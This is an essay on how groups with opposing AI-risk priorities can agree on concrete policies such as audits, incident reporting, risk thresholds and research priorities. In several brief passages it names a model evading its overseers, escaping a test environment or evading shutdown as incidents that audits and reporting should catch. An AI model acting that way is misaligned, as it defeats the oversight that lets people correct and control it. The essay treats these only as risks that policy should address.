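Lawyers have long experience of acting together without a shared theory. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and on a modest reason for it, but leave out their deeper principles. Three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because ecosystems depend on those species, and a third because an obscure plant may yield a medicine.

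Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, was mainly describing how judges work. They have many cases, little time, and colleagues they have to keep working with. Sunstein (1995) says in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when judges disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. The lectures open with a remark by Justice Stephen Breyer that A and B would recognise. Breyer was explaining why the commission that wrote the US sentencing guidelines had relied on past practice instead of working out a rational order of crimes. He suggested that anyone who doubted the difficulty should rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, ask friends to do the same, and see whether the lists match.

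Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They name four promising areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on tools for steering what people see and do. In the last area, A and B would support the same restrictions for different reasons. A might object to what companies already do with personal data, while B might fear that a future government will use the same tools to make its values permanent.

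### What happens when the details are due

Sætra and Danaher mention independent audits, which aren't among those four areas, as a measure that both sides might back. A and B could both sign a statement that AI companies must let outsiders audit their systems, and might find out only afterwards that they had different audits in mind. A wants to know whether a hiring system turns down qualified women, while B wants to know whether a new model can help somebody build a weapon or can evade its overseers.

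| Detail to settle | What A might need | What B might need |
|---|---|---|
| **When auditors test** | After release, on real applicants | Before release, inside the company |
| **What auditors see** | Decisions and their effects on each group | The model's inner workings |
| **Smallest incident to report** | A pattern of refusals, each of them minor | An escape from a test that harmed nobody |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that experts also have little consensus on how outsiders should assess the most capable models, what the assessment should cover, or what should happen to the results. Auditors who see only a model's answers tend to miss risks, but companies worry that deeper access will expose their secrets. In many early audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication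 of bad results. Such arrangements also favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how a system affects people, which would be a particular problem for A. Proposed remedies include paying auditors from a common fund, having a regulator assign them in rotation, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings.

Incident reporting raises similar problems. The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rely on voluntary participation, and their records are hard to combine. Suppose a new law requires companies to report any incident that causes a death or more than $1 million in damage. This seemingly neutral rule would miss an unfair loan refusal, however often the system repeated it, and a model that escaped its test environment but did no damage. A and B can solve this fairly easily, without either group giving anything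 up, by adding two more triggers, one for the number of people affected and one for the kind of behaviour.

Enforcement is harder because it brings back the scarcity that the agreement avoided. If 200 systems qualify for an audit and the regulator can manage 20 a year, someone has to choose which ones. Sunstein describes how US legislators created large agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving the specifics to people who were not party to the agreement. A and B could likewise leave the choice of audits to officials, but then the officials would rank the harms for them. Or they could reserve ten audits for each group's list, a crude compromise that doesn't require the groups to agree on how to weigh discrimination against catastrophe.

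Stix and Maas acknowledge the danger of agreeing on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible. They call this a worst-of-both-worlds outcome because it discourages open argument about principles without producing a usable policy. They recommend agreeing only on concrete measures, such as a certificate that requires specific safety tests. They also warn that an agreement may break down without notice when AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. Settling early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better one.

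These objections are good reasons to negotiate the details before announcing an agreement, but weaker reasons to avoid agreements altogether, because even an audit programme that suits neither group perfectly would produce evidence that both now lack. The groups shouldn't cite their shared support as proof that a measure works, though, since they can support the same measure while holding opposite beliefs.

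### Setting a limit for each harm

Another way to avoid a common ranking is to set a tolerability threshold for each harm, a level of risk above which a body has said it will act or stop. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from two industries, whose regulators did not have to decide whether a plane crash is worse than a nuclear accident. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the usual rule is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

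Groups can also agree that a risk is too high while disagreeing about how high it is. In the 2023 study, the two groups' median estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. Spread evenly over the years, those are about 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 385 a year.

| Limit on the yearly risk | Sceptics (1 in 64,000) | Concerned group (1 in 385) |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 1,000** | Within the limit | Over the limit |
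| **1 in 10,000** | Within the limit | Over the limit |
| **1 in 100,000** | Over the limit | Over the limit |

With a limit of 1 in 100,000, both groups would call for action despite the gap between their estimates. That limit is only ten times stricter than the nuclear industry's limit for unacceptable risk, even though it concerns the death or ruin of nearly everybody. The calculation makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive late and would probably put the risk for the next few years well below their average. The limit also has to cover all companies together. If ten companies each ran a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 1 in 10,000.

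Setting a threshold is still a judgement about values. Someone who sees rights as limits on trade-offs might want no wrongful refusals at all, which no recruiter, human or automated, could achieve. And if several harms exceed their thresholds at once, a government with little money still has to rank them. Thresholds work best when the company that creates a risk has to pay for reducing it, because then the measures don't draw on a shared budget.

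### Who decides what is acceptable

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. It asks developers of the most capable models to apply criteria for acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin. The margin allows for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, and users who bypass the safeguards. If a risk is too high, the developer should add safeguards and reassess the risk, and hold back or withdraw the model if that isn't enough. The developer also has to give its reasons for releasing a model. The code accepts risk estimates in several forms, including a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

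The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for the whole industry.

Most AI companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger some response, rather than stating a level of risk. When a model reaches a threshold, Meta's framework can require the company to withhold it or stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI respond with stricter safeguards. Ability is easier to test than risk, but it is a rough substitute. The danger from a model with knowledge of pathogens, for example, depends partly on who wants to misuse it and what else they would need.

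Ziosi and colleagues find several things missing from these frameworks:

- **Safety margins.** Many frameworks have none, despite the EU code.
- **A fixed point of comparison.** Some companies ask only how much risk a model adds to what already exists, such as a competitor's model. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk nearly doubles after seven releases, and every release passes.
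- **Harms that don't show up in a test of ability.** Discrimination depends on where people use a system and on whom, so capability thresholds suit B's concerns much better than A's.
- **A rule for the whole model.** Companies seldom say whether one unacceptable risk makes the model unacceptable.

If each harm had its own threshold, the answer to the last point would be yes. Older industries sometimes use a different rule, which lets an operator accept a risk after reducing other risks by at least as much. Applying that rule to AI would require a trade-off rate between, say, wrongful refusals and bioweapons, which would return A and B to their original disagreement over how to rank harms.

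An outside body could instead set one threshold for A's main harm and another for B's. Each group might give up little by accepting the other's threshold. For example, if A is right that catastrophe is very unlikely, most models should pass a good test for it. A would still have a reason to object if the test were expensive or often raised false alarms, so the groups would need to discuss the test as well as the threshold.

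### What the Singapore Consensus agreed on

The broadest recent agreement on AI risks is about research. In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore, and in July they published the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It lists contributors rather than signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from government institutes, universities and civil society. The list also includes Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, whose organisations published the two letters of 2023. The four researchers who responded to the pause letter are not on the list, but it doesn't show whether they were invited.

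The contributors agreed on research in four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after release, and helping society withstand failures and misuse. They added the fourth area in 2026 because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them. The document covers sexual deepfakes and chatbots that encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves, as well as bioweapons and loss of control. It calls for agreed risk thresholds and shared incident reporting across all of them. It points out that competing aircraft makers already pool accident data because a crash hurts the whole industry.

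It achieved this breadth partly by leaving out the hardest disputes. The document covers technical research and excludes policy, so it doesn't settle whether companies should stop training more powerful models, a question that had divided people in 2023. The contributors also acknowledge that they don't all agree on how to prioritise the research they recommend. Leaving priorities unsettled is easier with a list of research topics than with a budget. A's supporters might also notice that the document's seven policy areas include child safety and mental health but not discrimination.

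The contributors don't claim that research is enough. They write that existing methods could have prevented some recent incidents, and that companies lacked sufficient incentive to use them. They also report that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing an earlier threshold. A company may have good reasons to do so, but outsiders get little assurance from a limit that the company can change just when it applies.

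### A procedure for A and B

The two groups could move from ratings to action in four steps.

1. **Record the ratings separately.** Each group writes down its likelihoods, severities and reasons, and nobody averages them.
2. **Mark the measures that both groups support.** Each measure should be detailed enough to carry out, including who pays and who enforces it.
3. **Name the estimate or value behind each remaining dispute.** Each group says whether it would change its mind about the measure if it accepted the other's likelihood. If so, they are divided by an estimate. If not, the cause is probably a value.
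4. **Set a date for review.** The groups also name events that would bring the date forward.

After the third step, their record might look like this:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | What divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reporting with all four triggers** | For | For | Nothing |
| **Twenty outside audits a year** | For | For | Which systems come first; each group chooses ten |
| **A halt to training more powerful models** | Against | For | An estimate: A puts catastrophe at 1% and B at 20%, and A would support a halt above 10% |
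| **A ban on automated detection of welfare fraud** | For | Against | A value: whether savings can excuse false accusations |

The groups can start on reporting and audits at once. More evidence about catastrophe might settle the dispute over the halt, so the groups could choose forecasts that would move A towards 10% or B below it. Better data on fraud detection probably wouldn't settle the dispute over the ban, so an elected government would have to decide it after considering both groups' reasons.

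A year is a sensible interval for the review because AI is changing fast. The review could come sooner if an evaluator finds that a model can evade shutdown, or if automated screening wrongly rejects more than a million applicants. Before the measures start, each group should write down what would count as failure. For A, that might be a year of audits in which nobody gained access to data on rejected applicants. Existing measures should stay in force until the groups agree on a replacement. If the measures lapsed automatically, the group that needed them less could demand concessions for renewing them.
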